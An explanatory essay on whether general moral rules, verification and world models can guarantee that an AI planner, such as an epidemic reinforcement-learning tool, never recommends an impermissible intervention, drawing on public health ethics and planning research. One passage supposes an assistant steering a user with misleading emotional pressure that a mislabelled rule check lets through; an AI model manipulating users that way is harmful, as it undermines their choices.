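# Can general rules guarantee that an AI planner never recommends a morally impermissible intervention?

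## The planner, the duties and what a guarantee would require

An AI planner is a computer system that searches for a course of action that meets a goal and recommends it to the person or body that decides. A health agency might use one to compare quarantine rules, a hospital to choose treatments, a relief organisation to allocate food, or an army to select targets. Each recommendation is an intervention, meaning an action or set of actions that changes people's situation for some end and may harm or restrict some of them. An intervention is permissible if carrying it out is not morally wrong, given all the relevant facts. Since some interventions are plainly impermissible, an obvious idea is to write general rules in advance and have the planner apply them to every case, to ensure that it never recommends an impermissible one. Whether rules can ensure this is a question for both computer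 science and moral philosophy.

Public health is a good place to begin because it has both working planners with published mathematics and a literature on when a state may restrict some people to protect others.

### How an epidemic planner works

Many recent epidemic planners use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and shifts its behaviour towards those that score well. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 19 such papers from 2020 to mid-2025. The problem is usually expressed as a Markov decision process. *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shows the parts of this process clearly. A state records how many people are susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated at one moment, by region and by group. An action sets every available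 measure to some level for the coming week, for example 82% school closure. A simulator computes the next state from the current state and the action. A reward function then scores the step, in this tool as the negative of that week's costs from the measures and the disease. A plan is a sequence of actions, and the goal is to find the plan with the lowest total cost.

The planner's action set is the set of options it can consider. Its world model is its description of the situation and of what each action would cause, which in this tool means the current state plus the simulator. The planner cannot recommend a measure missing from its action set or account for an effect missing from its world model.

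The reason to use a machine is the size of the search. Mai and colleagues point out that three measures, each either on or off, give eight combinations a week, so a year of weekly choices gives 8^52 possible plans, or about 10^47. Nobody can check these one by one and remove the objectionable ones, so anything that keeps them out has to be general.

The planner's values are encoded in its reward. Mai and colleagues price a death at $100,000, a day of infection at $173, and a day of school or workplace closure at $1.80 for each person affected, so one death weighs about as much as 55,600 person-days of closure. The reward has no separate term for lost liberty, lost privacy or unfairness. In one test setting, with two million people, a two-dose vaccine and 100 initial infections, the better of their two learning algorithms found plans costing about $81 million on average. A hand-made "lax"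 plan cost $116 million, and an "aggressive" one with early school and workplace closures cost nearly $1.6 billion. The learned plan was to enforce masks and vaccinate as fast as possible for almost 150 days, then relax, without ever closing schools or workplaces.

This result shows that the search works, but it is no evidence that the plan is right, because the comparison applied the same prices to every plan, in the same simulator the tool had trained on. Mai and colleagues note that the tool might favour workplace closures if they were cheaper or more effective.

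A second tool shows more clearly how a planner's recommendations depend on the weight given to each harm. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, replayed 300 days of the English epidemic from August 2020. Every ten days their planner updates its estimates from the number of patients in intensive care and picks one of four levels, from no intervention to full lockdown. Below a crisis threshold, the daily score falls by one point for each occupied bed and by a penalty for restrictions. The penalty grows the longer a restriction lasts, and the user multiplies it by a chosen weight. The tenth consecutive day of full lockdown lowers the score as much as 1,600 occupied beds when the weight is 0.2, and as much as 6,400 when it is 0.8. At 0.2 the planner chose strict measures and cut the intensive-care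 load well below the historical one. At the higher weights it tended to avoid strict measures, even where more patients ended up in intensive care. Iannucci and colleagues say that policymakers can freely change the reward to suit their priorities. It follows that two governments with the same epidemic and the same software can receive opposite recommendations.

Neither tool uses a moral rule to remove options. Whatever officials care about enters as a cost, and the planner minimises the total. People in the field already know that the lowest-cost plan may be morally troubling. Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*.

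Neither tool carries out interventions such as school closures. Mai and colleagues leave the final choice to policymakers, partly because it may depend on intangibles such as culture or politics. People can therefore refuse, amend or delay a recommendation before it takes effect, but how much time they have to do so depends on the setting. During the pandemic, Greece used a learning system called Eva, which Liu and colleagues describe, to allocate scarce coronavirus tests among travellers at 40 border entry points. Border staff with a queue in front of them presumably have little time to reconsider each allocation, while a cabinet debating a lockdown has more.

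For the purposes of a guarantee, a recommendation counts as impermissible if carrying out the intervention would be impermissible. Officials may well catch a bad recommendation, but a guarantee that the planner never makes one cannot depend on their review.

### Five conditions on public health interventions

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, give an influential account of when an intervention is justified. They begin with nine general moral considerations, which are listed in *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health*, a review of six such frameworks by ten Have, de Beaufort and colleagues (2010). Three express the goals of public health: producing benefits, preventing harms, and achieving the best balance of benefits over harms and other costs. The other six can conflict with those goals. They are fairness, respect for people's own choices, privacy,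 keeping promises, honesty, and trust. None of the nine is absolute, and they have no fixed ranking. An intervention's infringement is the moral cost of going against any of those six considerations, such as lost liberty, privacy or fairness.

The goals of public health may override the other considerations if the intervention meets five conditions, which Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, quote and analyse:

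- Effectiveness: the infringement will probably protect public health.
- Proportionality: the probable health benefits outweigh the infringement.
- Necessity: no less morally troubling alternative would achieve the same goal.
- Least infringement: officials keep the infringement as small as they can.
- Public justification: officials explain and defend the infringement to the people it affects and to the public.

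Effectiveness is mostly a matter of evidence. Officials have to provide public justification themselves, whichever option a planner chooses, although the planner might supply some of the reasons. The other three conditions are proportionality, necessity and least infringement. Allen and Selgelid argue that the last two are the same requirement, so for a planner the three conditions reduce to two duties. Necessity is the duty not to choose an intervention when an equally effective and less infringing one is available. Proportionality is the duty not to impose harm or infringement that the expected benefit does not justify. A third and more demanding duty, optimal tradeoff, requires the best balance among several values that cannot all be fully served.

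Childress and colleagues described their work as a rough conceptual map, and ten Have and colleagues list no analytic tool in it, such as a questionnaire or a procedure that leads from a case to a verdict. Marckmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) wrote their own framework, in *Putting Public Health Ethics into Practice*, to supply more method. Its principles still bind only prima facie, meaning that users must follow each one unless it conflicts with an obligation at least as strong. Users also have to make the principles specific to the case and weigh them against each other.

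A planner cannot apply the word "outweigh" until somebody has specified how much benefit outweighs how much infringement. It needs operational rules, which people state in advance in terms the planner can check, and which the planner applies to every case. Most of the difficulty lies in turning the five conditions into operational rules.

### The guarantee and its three parts

Let $S$ be the set of situations that can arise, $R(s)$ the planner's recommendation in situation $s$, and $\mathrm{Perm}(s)$ the set of options that are permissible in $s$. The guarantee is then:

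$$R(s) \in \mathrm{Perm}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

The formula must hold for every situation in $S$, including those that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, so a planner that gets 999 situations in 1,000 right does not satisfy it. Because the conditions above concern probable benefits, a recommendation can be permissible on a fair estimate of the odds and still turn out badly. A bad outcome therefore does not by itself refute the guarantee.

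A planner has no direct access to $s$. It applies its rules to whatever its world model reports. So write $\mathrm{Pass}(s)$ for the options that would pass the rules given a true description of the situation, and $\mathrm{Pass}_M(s)$ for those that pass given the world model's description. The guarantee follows if this chain holds in every situation:

$$R(s) \in \mathrm{Pass}_M(s) \subseteq \mathrm{Pass}(s) \subseteq \mathrm{Perm}(s)$$

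The first link is that the planner obeys its rules. The second is that the world model describes the case correctly, or at least that its errors never let through an option that a true description would have blocked. The third is that the rules are sound, meaning that they never let an impermissible option through. A rule set is complete if it never blocks a permissible option, which is the reverse inclusion, $\mathrm{Perm}(s) \subseteq \mathrm{Pass}(s)$.

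Each of the three links can fail while the other two hold. Obedience can fail because the planner that Mai and colleagues trained draws its actions at random from a probability distribution that a neural network produces. If the network gives a forbidden action even a small probability, the planner will eventually choose it unless a separate check removes it. A guarantee therefore requires either such a check or a proof that the probability is zero.

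Soundness can fail even when the planner follows its rules and predicts outcomes perfectly. Suppose the only rule is that a measure must save more money than it costs. A planner could follow this rule and recommend publishing the names and addresses of everyone infected, which is cheap and might well keep the neighbours away. A human official would probably never think of that option, or would reject it at once. But a planner searching 10^47 plans for the lowest cost will tend to find any cheap plan that its rules fail to exclude.

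A planner can follow a sound rule and still recommend the wrong intervention if its world model is inaccurate. For example, a rule might forbid compulsory isolation wherever voluntary testing would work as well. If the simulator underestimates how many people would come forward for a test, the planner could apply the rule correctly to the wrong numbers and recommend isolation that the city does not need.

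*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same division. It proposes an engineering programme to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, built from a verifier, a safety specification and a world model. The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, which corresponds to the first link. It cannot show that the specification is the right one. The paper acknowledges that getting the specification right becomes hard outside narrow engineering tasks. One of its examples, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, is close to the present case. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. People also disagree about borderline cases of "harm".

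They also calculate how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model goes wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe relative to the model will meet its specification for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a planner with weekly steps and an error rate of 1% per step, this lower bound falls to about 59% after a year. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors are harmless, but the proof alone does not show that.

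Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews the literature and concludes that one cannot infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can each lead to unsafe decisions. The English replay shows how little existing tests may reveal about the link between accuracy and safety. Iannucci and colleagues checked that their model closely reproduces the historical intensive-care curve. But to generate the outcomes of measures that England never took, they used the same epidemic model that the planner uses. If people respond to a lockdown in some way that the model omits, the test will contain the same error as the planner. *Guaranteed Safe AI* more cautiously requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to err on the conservative side. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn,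 Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally as well as use for prediction. It cites early results, including models with measurable error, but presents the overall proposal as a vision.

### Why recommending nothing is no escape

Soundness alone seems easy to achieve. A rule set that blocks every option is sound, because a planner that recommends nothing never recommends anything impermissible. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more reasonable version, "conservative" specifications that are sufficient but not necessary for safety. In the terms used here, these are sound but incomplete, so they also block some permissible options.

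Taken to the limit, the idea fails, because the epidemic continues while the planner recommends nothing. In the English tool, "no intervention" is one of the four levels and has consequences like the other three. One system in Liu and colleagues' survey lists "do nothing" as the first of its nine actions. If officials follow a planner that proposes no measure, the existing policy stays in force. Keeping that policy is an option like any other, and sometimes it clearly does not belong to $\mathrm{Perm}(s)$. For example, if a laboratory finds dangerous bacteria in a town's water and a warning would cost almost nothing and restrict nobody, giving no warning is wrong. Childress and colleagues include preventing harm among their nine considerations for this reason.

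Inaction is also subject to moral assessment, but it is not always wrong when action would help. Marckmann and colleagues hold that losing some health benefit by choosing a milder measure is not in itself an argument for a more restrictive one, since the benefit must still be balanced against the social harm of the restriction.

A planner could also report that no option passes its rules and return the case to an official, which is often sensible. The guarantee then covers only the situations in which the planner makes a recommendation, and the official still has to choose, with waiting as one of the choices. A guarantee over all of $S$ requires rules that are sound and that allow at least one option in every situation. The second requirement is much weaker than completeness, but it rules out a rule set that blocks everything. Both requirements can be met only if the planner's action set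 contains a permissible option in every situation.

### A running example

The following example is invented and uses round figures. A city expects 1,000 severe cases of an infectious disease if it does nothing. Its planner has five other options, which all cost the same amount of money.

| Option | Measure | Severe cases averted: estimate (range) | Restricted person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Voluntary testing with paid leave | 400 (250 to 550) | 0 |
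| B | Home isolation of cases | 600 (450 to 700) | 50,000 |
| E | Three-day quarantine of one poor district of 15,000 people | 600 | 45,000 |
| A and B | Both measures together | 750 | 60,000 |
| C | 14-day city-wide stay-at-home order | 800 (700 to 850) | 1,400,000 |

A restricted person-day is one person under restriction for one day. Option E restricts 15,000 people for three days, which makes 45,000 person-days, and the figure for C corresponds to a city of 100,000. A and B together avert fewer cases than the sum of their separate effects because the two measures would prevent many of the same infections. They restrict more people than B alone because testing finds more cases to isolate. The ranges show the planner's uncertainty, and those of A and B overlap between 450 and 550. All these numbers come from the city's world model. The last column counts only days of restriction, so it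 leaves out privacy, how hard a day at home is for different households, and how the city chose the people it restricts.

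## Writing moral rules into a planner, and what a proof then covers

The city's table of options lists what each measure does but contains no moral rule, so a planner working from it would not reject the quarantine of the poor district on moral grounds. Somebody has to assign moral values to the actions and their effects, and define which plans are permissible given those values. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, did this for a standard kind of automated planner. They defined permissibility in six ways, each following a well-known moral principle, and worked out how much computation it takes to check a plan against each definition.

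### A planning task with moral values

In this formalism, a planning task has variables, actions, an initial state and a goal. Each variable has a finite list of possible values, and a fact is one variable with one of its values, such as "the lever is on the left". Actions change facts. Some actions belong to the planner, while others are outside events that happen at set times, such as a trolley rolling forward. A plan is a sequence of the planner's own actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. Nothing is random, so the same plan always has the same result.

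The modeller then adds a function $u$ that assigns a number to every fact and to each of the planner's actions. A negative number means morally bad, zero means indifferent, and a positive number means good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts:

$$u(s)=\sum_{f \in s} u(f)$$

In Lindner and colleagues' framework, each action has its own value, separate from the values of its effects. The two do not have to agree, because on some moral views an act is right or wrong regardless of its effects. The modeller decides whether to make them consistent.

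They judge whole plans rather than single actions because an early step can look bad on its own and still be necessary for a later gain. A testing centre, for example, costs money in the week it opens but prevents infections only later.

The test cases are two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which kills him. In both models, the survival of the five is worth 5 and their death −5, while the one man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever is worth 0 as an action, and pushing the man is worth −1. In both cases, acting leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing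 leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4.

### Six principles and two trolleys

Under the deontological definition, a plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative value, so pulling the lever is permissible and pushing the man is not. The utilitarian definition ignores the values of actions and requires the final state to be at least as good as every other state the planner could have reached, $u(s_n) \geq u(s')$. Under this definition, pulling and pushing are both permissible, and doing nothing is impermissible.

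Do-no-harm forbids plans that cause harm. For each bad fact in the final state, the check tests whether deleting any combination of actions from the plan would make that fact disappear. If so, the plan caused that harm and is impermissible. Pulling the lever fails because the man on the side track would live if the bystander didn't pull it, and pushing fails for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes because it has no actions to delete.

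The Asimovian principle, based on the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, also forbids letting avoidable harm happen. A plan fails if any other plan would have avoided one of the bad facts in its final state. In both trolley cases, every option, including inaction, fails because it leaves somebody dead whom another plan would have saved.

Do-no-instrumental-harm allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. The check for this principle deletes effects instead of actions. If pulling the lever did not kill the man on the side track, the five would still survive, so his death is a side effect. If pushing the man did not put his body on the track, the trolley would kill the five, so his death is the means of saving them. Lindner and colleagues delete effects in every combination because a plan can include more than one means to the same goal. For example, a plan might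 light a room with both a lamp and a candle so that someone can see an object. The object stays visible if either light is removed, so only removing both shows that the plan depended on light.

The principle of double effect sets five conditions: every action is good or neutral, the goal contains something good, the goal contains nothing bad, no bad fact is a means to the goal, and the final state has a positive total value. Pulling the lever meets all five. Pushing the man violates two, because the act is bad in itself and his death is a means to the goal.

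| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing | Checking a given plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible | impermissible | permissible | polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible | permissible | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
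| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | impermissible | permissible | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |

Lindner and colleagues state most of these verdicts. Those on doing nothing under deontology, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect follow from their definitions.

If pushing the man is wrong, the utilitarian rule is unsound because it allows an impermissible plan. If pushing him is permissible, the other five rules are incomplete because they block a permissible plan. So a planner could apply all six definitions correctly and still reach some mistaken verdicts.

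One response is to require a plan to pass several rules at once. The combined set is sound if any one rule in it is sound. But each added rule can only remove options, and in these two cases the Asimovian principle removes all of them. Do-no-harm instead permits too much, because inaction always passes it, even in a case like the contaminated town water.

Under formal definitions, a plan can pass do-no-harm but fail do-no-instrumental-harm, even though causing no harm seems to imply using no harm as a means. Lindner and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the planner's action produces a harm that an outside event would bring about anyway. The plan passes do-no-harm because deleting the action would not avoid the harm, and it fails do-no-instrumental-harm because the goal depends on the action also producing the harm.

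### What it costs to check a plan

The last column of the table describes how fast the work of checking grows, in the worst case, as the planning task gets larger.

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the task. The deontological check is the easiest. It looks up the value of each action once, so a plan with 52 weekly actions takes 52 lookups.

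A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Naming one bad fact and the actions whose deletion removes it is enough to prove that a plan violates do-no-harm, and a single simulation can confirm the proof. Finding those actions is hard because 52 actions have 2^52 subsets, or about 4.5 quadrillion. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other in its class. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

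Lindner and colleagues prove the result for do-no-harm by turning a logic puzzle into a moral question. The puzzle is to find out whether any set of answers to some yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. They build a plan with one action for each variable, where keeping the action means yes and deleting it means no, and they arrange the effects so that a certain harm is avoidable only if some set of answers satisfies every condition. A fast way to tell whether such a plan causes harm would therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to do that. A similar construction works for do-no-instrumental-harm, and double effect is also hard to check because it includes that principle.

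PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an astronomically long time. It includes all of co-NP, and computer scientists believe that it is larger. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks are among the hardest problems in PSPACE because they compare a plan with everything else the planner could have done, so they have to search for plans that nobody has yet written down. The do-no-harm check examines only the plan it is given, by deleting parts of it.

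The proof for utilitarianism takes any planning problem and adds two bonuses worth 1 each. The planner can collect one immediately, but the other only after solving the original problem. Collecting the easy bonus and stopping is then the best available plan exactly when the original problem has no solution. Checking whether this one-step plan is the best is therefore as hard as finding out whether the original problem has a solution. If it isn't the best, there may be no short proof of that, because reaching the better state may require an exponentially long sequence of actions.

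A fixed horizon makes the utilitarian check somewhat easier. If no plan may run longer than 52 weeks, a better plan within that limit is a short proof that the given one is not optimal, so the problem is again in co-NP, though still hard. Nobody compared the plans from Mai and colleagues' tool with all of the roughly 10^47 alternatives, so nobody could certify them under a rule that demands the best plan. The duty of necessity also refers to alternatives.

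These are worst-case results about large tasks. A planner can instantly check the city's few options against any of the principles. The difficulty comes from combinations, which *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates with a salad bar. If the taste of a mixture does not follow from the taste of its ingredients, finding the best salad from 30 ingredients means considering more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years at one per second. Public health measures interact in the same way, as voluntary testing and home isolation do in the city, so a planner cannot value each measure separately and add up the results.

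Stenseke analyses problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, finds that most of them are intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is plausible if a perfect machine must find the best action in every case within a realistic time. The guarantee requires less, because the planner only has to recommend a plan that passes the check, and it can block any plan it could not check in time. Slow checks then rule out some permissible plans but do not make the planner unsound. This becomes a serious problem in an emergency if the planner cannot check any acceptable plan in time, because it is then left with inaction.

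### Questions that no program can always answer

Some questions have no general algorithm that answers them, however long it runs. The best known is the halting problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly every time. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that the tester gets wrong. The program would run the tester on itself and do the opposite, looping forever if the tester predicts that it will stop and stopping if the tester predicts that it will not.

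*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) builds a trolley case on this theorem. A villainess who claims to have reformed has written the control software for a railway switch, and she hands over the complete source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. No algorithm makes the right choice in every such case, even though one of the two choices is clearly right, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance.

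The problem remains even if she also promises that her software always finishes quickly. She could write a controller that, given an input of length $n$, simulates $n$ steps of some other program and sets the switch wrongly only if that program stops within those steps. Every run is short, but whether any input causes a disaster depends on whether the other program ever stops, which is the halting problem again.

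*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) compares the theorem in significance to Descartes' "cogito, ergo sum" and describes it as a fundamental limitation of every computational system, including artificial agents. The limitation is real, but it applies to a single method that would have to be right about all programs. It does not imply that a machine must fail on any particular moral question, or on a restricted family of them. Englert and colleagues also do not claim that a human guard would do better than the robot.

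Englert and colleagues supply most of the reply themselves. They note that an algorithm can answer the halting problem for some inputs, and they recommend that the producer of an intelligent machine provide a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof of compliance. The inspector then no longer has to analyse arbitrary code and can reject anything without a valid proof. As with plans that take too long to check, this approach is sound but incomplete, because it also rejects some harmless software whose producers could not prove compliance.

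Most planners do not face the halting problem. The tasks that Lindner and colleagues study have finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, so a program can settle all six of their questions, given enough time. A program can also settle them for a planner that sets school closure levels for 52 weeks, if the planner's model is finite. That planner would face the halting problem if its possible actions included arbitrary software, for example if a health agency let it recommend any contact-tracing app that a company submits.

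Researchers have checked restricted systems. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, an agent that ranks the plans from an underlying planner by the ethical principles they violate. Its developers used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite model can reach. They verified that if a plan violates a principle, ETHAN selects it only when every other available option is worse according to its ethical policy. The proof covers every case in the model, but it establishes only that ETHAN picks the least bad option by its own ranking, and that option can still be impermissible if the ranking is wrong.

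### Newer designs and their tests

ETHAN's ranking is one way to handle a case in which every option breaks some rule, as in both trolley cases under the Asimovian principle. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) call such a case a moral conflict. They write each value as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about a whole course of events, such as "this never happens". A moral conflict is a situation in which no plan of any length satisfies all the values. The planner then has to give up some of them, but keeping as many as possible leads to absurd ties. If the values are "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", a plan that violates only the first ties with a plan that violates only the second. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort values into levels and use a lower level only to break ties at the higher ones.

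Somebody still has to supply the ranking, and Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that a machine learn it from criticism. Their design gives a reinforcement learning agent a moral shield, a filter that removes actions before the agent chooses among the rest. The shield derives the agent's obligations from rules that link a fact to a kind of action. In their example, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. One rule requires it to wait if a person is on the bridge, and another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. Sometimes the robot can reach the drowning person only by knocking the person on the bridge into the water. It then follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks one at random if the rules have no ranking.

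A "moral judge", who may be a human, watches for wrong actions and tells the robot what it should have done and why. For example, if the robot waited while someone drowned, the judge says it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it acted on.

The robot starts with no rules and learns each one only after violating it, so the design cannot guarantee that violations never happen. Baum and colleagues distinguish between actions justified by the reasons the agent has and actions justified by the reasons there actually are. The shield ensures that the robot's actions are justified in the first sense, but it ensures the second only if, as they assume, the feedback teaches the agent good reasons. They leave evaluating the design to future work.

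Epidemics also involve chance, which the plans of Lindner and colleagues leave out. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that handles probabilities and several moral theories together. It compares policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation that may arise. There is a reasonable complaint in hindsight against a policy's outcome if another policy could have led to a better result by one of the theories and was also better in expectation. The policy's score is the number of complaints against each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability, and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest score.

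The case study concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla, who has some. In the simplest version, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits two hours for a delivery. If he takes Carla's insulin without permission, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. The two moral theories, utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing, have equal rank. Waiting scores 0.84, the probability that Hal dies, because his death gives grounds for complaint. Stealing scores 1 because every outcome violates the ban, so waiting has the lowest score.

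In a more detailed version, with ten-minute steps and a chance of arrest, the planner recommended stealing even with a ban in force. When Kolker and colleagues ranked Carla's welfare above Hal's, it recommended that Hal wait at home. So the recommendation depends on the ranking and on the details of the model. The planner always returns the least objectionable policy, even when that policy has a positive score, and Kolker and colleagues treat such cases as moral dilemmas. The planner took less than a tenth of a second on a problem with 286 combinations of state and time, but they expect time and memory to grow exponentially and recommend it only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

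A larger simulation shows that perfect obedience to a rule may mean little. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) compares five designs for a rescue robot that may depart from its assigned task on moral grounds. A user assigns the robot one of five victims to rescue, each with a deadline. The moral rule is to stay out of hazard zones, such as areas of fire or flooding. Three of the designs enforce this rule, and none of these entered a hazard zone in any of 1,000 random scenarios.

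In one experiment, hazard zones were no slower to cross than other ground, so the hazard rule was the only reason to avoid them. A robot without moral rules rescued the assigned victim in every scenario, while a robot that followed the hazard rule and otherwise stuck to its task did so in 81%. Whether a rescuer should avoid hazard zones when that sometimes means failing to rescue the assigned victim is a moral question that can't be settled by counting rule violations.

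The other two rule-abiding designs could also stop to help victims they met on the way. One accepted any detour that raised its utility score and avoided the hazard zones, and it saved the assigned victim in 51% of scenarios. The other accepted a detour only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time. It saved the assigned victim in 81% of scenarios and rescued more people overall, an average of 1.54 against 1.36. Both always followed the hazard rule, despite this difference in whom they saved. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues add that the rules they tested are specific to search and rescue, so another domain would need its own.

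### From the situation to the symbols

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) proposes building checkable moral rules into an AI system's development as well as its choice of actions. The demonstration is a short program that describes each candidate action by yes-or-no flags, such as whether the action endangers human life, violates autonomy or discriminates. Each flag corresponds to a rule with a priority. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ, and reports a tie if they don't differ at any priority. Non-discrimination is a hard constraint, so the program rejects any action that violates it whenever some other action violates no hard constraint.

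The rules contain no exceptions. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program prefers lying to telling the truth, because only the truth endangers a life and life ranks above truthfulness. Drechsler and Plump present worked examples of this kind rather than an empirical test. They also say that the guarantee depends on how the situation is translated into flags. In one of their examples, an assistant uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user's decision. The program rejects this if the flag for manipulation is set. If the translation wrongly classifies the pressure as acceptable persuasion, the program can apply its rules correctly and still choose the manipulation.

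In the city example, changing this translation changes the recommendation even though the rules and their priorities stay the same. If the modeller flags an option as endangering life and causing serious harm whenever it leaves any severe cases, every option gets both flags, so they cancel out. The quarantine of the poor district is rejected as discriminatory, and the other compulsory measures lose because they restrict autonomy. Voluntary testing, which averts 400 severe cases, then ties with doing nothing. If the modeller instead sets both flags only when more than 500 severe cases remain, testing and inaction are eliminated, and home isolation ties with the city-wide stay-at-home order, which imposes 28 times as many restricted days. Drechsler and Plump call their scheme intentionally simple and suggest thresholds and quantitative risk as extensions, but a modeller would have to choose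 those too.

The definitions of Lindner and colleagues are just as sensitive. Suppose a modeller records the city's severe cases in a single variable and labels its possible values, including 1,000 and 600, as bad. Voluntary testing then ends with the bad fact "600 severe cases". Without testing there would be 1,000 cases, so that fact would not hold. By the letter of the do-no-harm definition, testing has therefore caused a harm and is impermissible. The modeller can avoid this by describing the same city with a separate variable for each resident, ill or well. If the 600 residents who fall ill despite the testing would have fallen ill anyway, the testing harms none of them and satisfies the definition.

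Labels matter in the same way. In the footbridge case, deontology blocks the push only because the modeller gave pushing the value −1. If the modeller had given it 0, the plan would pass, and the proof that it passes would be correct. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) distinguishes between verification, which checks an agent's actions against rules, and validation, which judges them by their consequences. Verification can't correct the label of the push, because it takes labels as given and the correction would require a moral judgement about pushing.

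In the earlier notation, a successful proof establishes $R(s) \in \mathrm{Pass}_M(s)$ for the cases it covers, meaning that the recommendation conforms to the stated rules, given the labels and the world model. This is still useful because it rules out a large class of failures, including a learned planner that occasionally picks a forbidden action at random. But a health agency could have a correct proof that its planner never recommends a discriminatory measure, and the planner could still recommend quarantining the poor district if the people who translated the options into symbols set the discrimination flag only for measures that name an ethnic or religious group.

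## The duty of necessity

A flag such as "discriminatory" describes one option on its own, whereas necessity compares it with less infringing options that work equally well. To turn this duty into an operational rule, let $X$ be the planner's action set, $e(x)$ the expected benefit of option $x$, and $i(x)$ its infringement. Option $x$ passes if

$$\text{no } y \in X \text{ has } e(y) \geq e(x) \text{ and } i(y) < i(x)$$

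An intervention can satisfy the rule even if it is not the only way to reach the goal. Allen and Selgelid point out that requiring it to be the only way would forbid intervention in many important cases, since there are often several ways to reach a public health goal. They base their reading on an example from Childress and colleagues, in which a health agency can get tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment either by offering incentives or by detaining them, and the two work equally well. Detention fails the rule in this case because the agency can get the same result without the moral harm of detaining people.

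The same test covers least infringement, because if an option passes, no equally effective option infringes less. Childress and colleagues hint that the two conditions differ when they suggest that a coercive measure must be necessary in degree as well as kind. Officials might then first choose the mildest kind of measure, such as a tax rather than a ban, and then its mildest version. Allen and Selgelid reply that a tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks is in effect a ban, so kinds and degrees overlap. The milder kind can also be the worse choice. A tax that applies only in the poorest areas might prevent as much obesity as a national ban and still infringe more, because it burdens the people who are worst off. A planner doesn't need the distinction, because school closure at 40% and at 82% are separate entries in its action set, just as a tax and a ban are, and the same test compares them all.

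### The test in the city

In the city example, the test removes only one of the six options, home isolation of the sick. Quarantining the poor district averts the same 600 severe cases with 45,000 restricted person-days instead of 50,000. The city-wide stay-at-home order passes because nothing else averts 800 cases, and testing and isolation together pass because nothing less restrictive averts 750. Voluntary testing and doing nothing pass automatically because they restrict nobody.

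Doing nothing would pass the test even in the town with the contaminated water, so a sound rule set needs other rules besides necessity.

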